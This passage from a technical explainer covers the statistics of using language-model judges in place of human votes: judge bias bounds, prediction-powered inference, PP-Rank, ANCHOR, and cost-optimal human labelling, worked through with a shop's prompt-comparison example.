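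Dorner and colleagues prove that if a judge agrees with the true scores a fraction r of the time, its average score can be off by up to 1 − r in either direction. Two policies scored separately could have opposite errors, so agreement alone guarantees their order only when their true average scores differ by more than 2(1 − r). At 85% agreement, that is 30 percentage points. Guaranteeing the order of policies two points apart would require more than 99% agreement.

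These are worst cases, but a judge can also favor the worse policy simply because the better one corrects more of the judge's mistakes. Suppose a judge answers 80 of 100 yes/no questions correctly. Policy X gets the same 80 right and five more, and policy Y gets the same 80 right and ten more. On the 20 questions the judge gets wrong, it marks a policy right only when the policy repeats its mistake. X therefore scores 95 and Y scores 90, although Y is better. When Dorner and colleagues used the answers of Llama-3 70B, which is 79% accurate on MMLU, to grade ten leading models, the resulting ranking was badly out of order.

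Choosing comparisons adaptively doesn't correct a model judge's bias. *When Can You Debias an LLM Judge?* (2026) tested a selection rule designed to find the best few items. With 120 verdicts from a Llama judge and no correction for its bias, the rule raised the share of the true best items found from 0.50 to only 0.51, because it was refining the judge's biased ranking.

*Prediction-Powered LLM Ranking with Adaptively Collected Human Feedback*, by Sargent and colleagues, also tested the coverage of intervals built only from the combined predictions of ten model judges, with no human votes. The lowest coverage of these intervals was 0.00 under each of the four selection rules. The judges had scored 30,000 extra prompts per trial, which made the intervals narrower but did not move them closer to the correct value.

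### Correcting the judge with some human votes

A modest number of human votes can remove the judge's average error. The method, called prediction-powered inference, has three steps.

1. The shop runs the judge on 10,000 stored messages that no person has voted on. It prefers B on 49% of them.
2. The shop draws another 500 messages from the same inbox and has both people and the judge compare the replies. People prefer B on 55% and the judge on 50%.
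3. The judge is five points too hard on B, so the shop adds five points to the 49% and gets 54%.

In symbols,

estimate = (judge's average on the unlabelled messages) + (average of human vote − judge's verdict on the labelled ones).

The judge's bias cancels, however large it is, because it appears in both terms with opposite signs. The result is 54% instead of the voters' 55% because the judge chose B slightly more often on the 500 messages than on the 10,000. That suggests the smaller sample happened to favor B, and the estimate adjusts for that.

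The variance of the estimate is

(variance of the judge's verdicts)/N + (variance of the human–judge gap)/n,

with N unlabelled and n labelled messages. If people and the judge agree on 85% of messages, the gap has a variance of 0.15 − 0.05² = 0.1475, compared with 0.2475 for a human vote. The standard error falls from 2.2 points with human votes alone to 1.8.

At 70% agreement the gap would vary more than the human votes do, and the correction would make the estimate worse. A weight λ prevents this:

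estimate = (human average) + λ × (judge's average on the unlabelled messages − judge's average on the labelled ones).

The shop ignores the judge when λ = 0 and uses the plain correction when λ = 1. The best value of λ is Cov(H, J) / ((1 + n/N) Var(J)), where H is the human vote and J is the judge's verdict. In the example, λ ≈ 0.67 and the estimate is 54.3%, about as precise as one from 950 human votes. The shop has to estimate λ from the labelled messages, which adds little error when there are hundreds of such messages.

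A model judge can multiply the effective number of human votes by 1/(1 − ρ²), where ρ is the correlation between its verdicts and the votes. This assumes that its verdicts are given the best weight and that there are plenty of messages without human votes for it to judge. If both people and the judge split about evenly between the two policies, ρ is about 2a − 1, where a is the rate at which they agree.

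| Agreement with individual votes | Correlation ρ | Each human vote counts as |
|---|---|---|
| 63% | 0.26 | 1.07 votes |
| 75% | 0.5 | 1.3 votes |
| 85% | 0.7 | 2.0 votes |
| 95% | 0.9 | 5.3 votes |

The first row roughly matches the 62.9% agreement that *Transfer Calibrated Prediction Powered Inference* (2026) reports between a small Llama-3 8B judge and Chatbot Arena's voters. The 66% agreement in *GDPval* would give about 1.1.

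The last row is not achievable for most matters of taste. Even a judge that knew exactly what share of people prefer each reply could not predict which of them would vote next. If two people agree on a fraction a of evenly split comparisons, no judge can multiply the effective number of votes by more than 1/(2(1 − a)). This limit is 1.7 at the 71% agreement in *GDPval* and 2.6 at the 81% agreement in MT-Bench. A fivefold gain requires people to agree at least 90% of the time.

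It may also be better to use the judge's predictions on only some inputs. *Do More Predictions Improve Statistical Inference?* (2026) proves that the variance falls further if the analyst uses the judge only where its predictions point in the right direction. The analyst has to identify those inputs from the human votes.

### When the judge is no better than the model it judges

Dorner and colleagues ask how many human labels any correction of this kind can save when the newest models are better than the available judges. They assume right-or-wrong scoring and a judge whose agreement with the true scores is at least 50% but no higher than the evaluated model's score. Then ρ² is at most one half, so the judge can at best double the effective number of human labels. If the judge makes half as many mistakes as the model, the limit rises to a factor of four.

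The limit applies to every unbiased estimate based on randomly chosen labels, however many verdicts the judge gives. In experiments on MMLU and MT-Bench, the possible gain from right-or-wrong verdicts stayed below a factor of two except when leading models judged the much weaker Llama 2 7B, and on MMLU it was often far lower. Using the judge's stated probabilities instead of its final answers helped somewhat.

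The bound has exceptions. Checking a reply can be much easier than writing it, as when the shop's judge only has to compare a stated returns period with the policy document. A team with plenty of data can also train a specialised judge. The theorem is also of little use for two closely matched policies, because the score in question is a win rate near 50% and any useful judge agrees with people more often than that. In that case, disagreement among the voters limits the possible gain, keeping it in much the same range on MT-Bench and *GDPval*.

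### When the messages change

The average gap between people and the judge holds only for messages like the ones the shop measured it on. Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2025) explain why in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*, for the case of right-or-wrong grading. Suppose a judge marks 90% of correct replies and 30% of incorrect ones as correct. If half the replies are correct, the judge's estimate is 60%, which is ten points too high. If 90% are correct, its estimate is 84%, which is six points too low. Subtracting the ten points measured on the first set would make the second estimate worse.

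Their alternative corrects the two kinds of error separately:

true share = (reported share + q₀ − 1) / (q₀ + q₁ − 1),

where q₁ is the share of correct replies the judge accepts and q₀ the share of incorrect ones it rejects. In the second case this gives (0.84 + 0.7 − 1)/0.6 = 0.90, the right answer. It works as long as q₀ and q₁ stay the same when the mix of correct and incorrect replies changes. The price is often a wider interval. With this judge and a reported share of 30%, it takes about 200 human-labelled replies to get an interval narrower than ten points, even with unlimited verdicts from the judge.

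### Human votes collected adaptively

The standard correction assumes that chance alone decides which comparisons people judge. Sargent and colleagues' method, PP-Rank, extends it to adaptive selection by dividing each human correction by its selection probability. It can also give each pair of models its own weight λ, to rely less on the judge for pairs it predicts badly. Here too, leaving out the selection probabilities lowers coverage. The ordinary correction's lowest coverage was 0.00 under two of the four selection rules and 0.17 under a third, while PP-Rank's stayed at 0.87 or 0.88, close to the intended 0.90.

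The next table compares PP-Rank with the weighted estimate. Both use the same votes, but PP-Rank also uses the judges' predictions for the 30,000 extra prompts.

| | Votes only | Votes and judges |
|---|---|---|
| Mean squared error of the scores | 0.0112 | 0.0072 |
| Average interval width | 0.341 | 0.276 |
| Ranks each model could hold | 2.07 | 1.87 |
| Trials with the whole ranking right | 29% | 36% |
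| Trials that certify the best model | 52% | 74% |

Adding the judges reduces the error by 36% and narrows the intervals by 19%, the same improvement as using about 15,600 votes without them. (The last row comes from the test with a rule aimed at first place.) The gain is well within the factor of two, but it matters a great deal for certification because many trials were just short of the evidence required.

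However, the "human" votes came from a reward model. It always picks the same winner from a given pair of responses, so voter disagreement could not limit the gain, and it may favor the same kinds of responses as the language models used as judges. The improvement would probably be smaller with real voters.

A second, fully synthetic simulation used the judge to save money rather than to add precision. Its four models were assigned the prices of real ones, from $0.07 to $40 per million tokens. Comparing the cheapest pair cost $0.23 per million tokens and the most expensive $43, and an analyst who wants scores for all four models has to compare every pair from time to time. With a good judge, PP-Rank needs fewer comparisons of the expensive pairs to reach the same precision.

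| Judge's correlation with the true preference probabilities | Reduction in cost |
|---|---|
| 1.00 (perfect) | 53% |
| 0.95 | 41% |
| 0.71 | 14% |
| 0.32 | 2% |
| 0 (uninformative) | 0.2% |

The saving is in the cost of running the compared models. The number of votes was the same throughout, so a platform that spends most of its money on voters would save much less. The saving also shrinks quickly as the judge gets worse, and a judge that correlates at 0.71 with the underlying probabilities is already fairly good.

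### A new model with no human votes

A leaderboard may want to place a new model on the day of its release. Zhou, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Human-Anchored Inference for Ranking New Models with Large Language Model Judges*, do this with ANCHOR, a method that learns how each judge differs from people on older models. It assumes that

P(judge prefers i to j) = 1 / (1 + e^(−(c(θᵢ − θⱼ) + h))),

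where θ is a model's score with human voters, c measures how strongly the judge responds to differences in that score, and h is a bias that depends on features of the two responses. Old human votes determine the scores of the old models, and old verdicts then determine c and h for each judge. With those fixed, the judges' verdicts on the new model reveal its θ.

Zhou and colleagues tested ANCHOR on 20 models from Chatbot Arena, hiding the human votes on one model at a time. Its typical error was 0.182, or about 32 Elo points, compared with 50 points for simply pooling human and model votes. On average, it ranked a model 0.55 places from where human voters ranked it. Its nominal 95% intervals contained the human score for only 14 of the 20 models, but the intervals did not account for uncertainty in the human scores.

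An error of 32 points is small enough to place a new model provisionally in the middle of the table, but too large to rank models that are two points apart. More verdicts from the judges help only up to a point, because the old human votes set the scale and their uncertainty remains. The method also assumes that judges treat the new model as they treated the old ones. If the new model writes in a style that no earlier model used, the old votes can't show how judges and people differ in their preference for that style.

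### When to pay for a human vote

Angelopoulos, Eisenstein and colleagues (2025), in *Cost-Optimal Active AI Model Evaluation*, treat the number of human votes as something to optimise. The judge predicts the human vote on every message, and the evaluator pays for a real one on a random share of them. The cheapest share for a given precision is

√((cost of a message with only the judge / price of a human vote) × E / (V − E)),

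where V is the variance of a human vote and E is the average squared error of the judge's prediction. If E is close to V, the rule is to ignore the judge and ask a person every time.

Suppose a message without a human vote costs the shop $0.03 ($0.02 for the two replies and $0.01 for the verdict), and the judge's probabilities are calibrated. For example, a judge that is right 85% of the time predicts 0.85 or 0.15.

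| Judge's agreement with people | Messages that need a human vote | Saving over human votes alone |
|---|---|---|
| 70% | 56% | 1% |
| 85% | 25% | 25% |
| 95% | 12% | 59% |

If the judge and human voters agree 85% of the time, the shop needs about 490 human votes, spread over some 2,000 messages, instead of 780 to detect a win probability of 0.55. The total cost falls from $406 to $306. At 70% agreement, setting up the judge is not worth the effort.

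Asking people more often where the judge is likely to be wrong can save more. The best probability of asking for a human vote is proportional to the judge's typical error on that kind of message, up to a maximum of 1. If the judge's squared error is 0.24 on refund requests and 0.04 on parcel questions, people should vote on refund requests about 2.4 times as often, and the votes must be weighted to correct for the uneven sampling.

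When Angelopoulos and colleagues estimated GPT-4's win rate against Claude 2.1 on Chatbot Arena prompts, this rule needed about 40% of the usual budget. But the reference votes were majority verdicts from ten runs of Gemini 1.5 Flash, and the judge was a small model trained to predict them. The result therefore shows that one model can stand in for another. On a question-answering task with real human labels, varying the rate by message added little to a fixed rate because the judge's uncertainty estimates varied little, so a fixed rate is the sensible default for a first experiment.

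If the shop is updating a prompt and has a clear right-or-wrong standard, it can also skip every message on which the old and new versions get the same result. *Pay Only for Disagreement* (2026) uses human labels only for the remaining messages, with a model judge to flag the suspicious ones. If the judge is bad, the shop spends money labeling the wrong messages, but the guarantee still holds because every disagreement has some minimum chance of human review.

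### When a judge alone is enough

A model judge can replace human votes when its possible bias is too small to change the decision. This is clearest for objective criteria. If the shop wants to know whether replies include the right form and the correct deadline, a judge with *MKA*'s error rate is accurate enough for any gap larger than a few points, and a program may do even better.

The choice of model judge also has little effect on the ranking when the gaps between models are large. In *Magis-Bench* (2026), a test of magistrate-level legal tasks, four judges ranked the models almost identically, with a concordance of 0.984 on a scale where 1 is perfect. This doesn't prove that lawyers would agree with the ranking.

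The shop can use the model judge to drop those of its twelve prompts that lose by a wide margin. Comparing the current prompt with the eleven others on 300 stored messages costs $69, including the replies. If a new prompt wins only 30% of these comparisons, the judge would have to be biased against it by more than 20 points for customers to prefer it, so the shop can usually drop it without collecting votes. A prompt that wins 46% should stay in until people have voted. The shop should also read a few dozen of the dropped prompt's replies, since a large bias against an unusual style could give a good prompt the same low win rate as a bad one.
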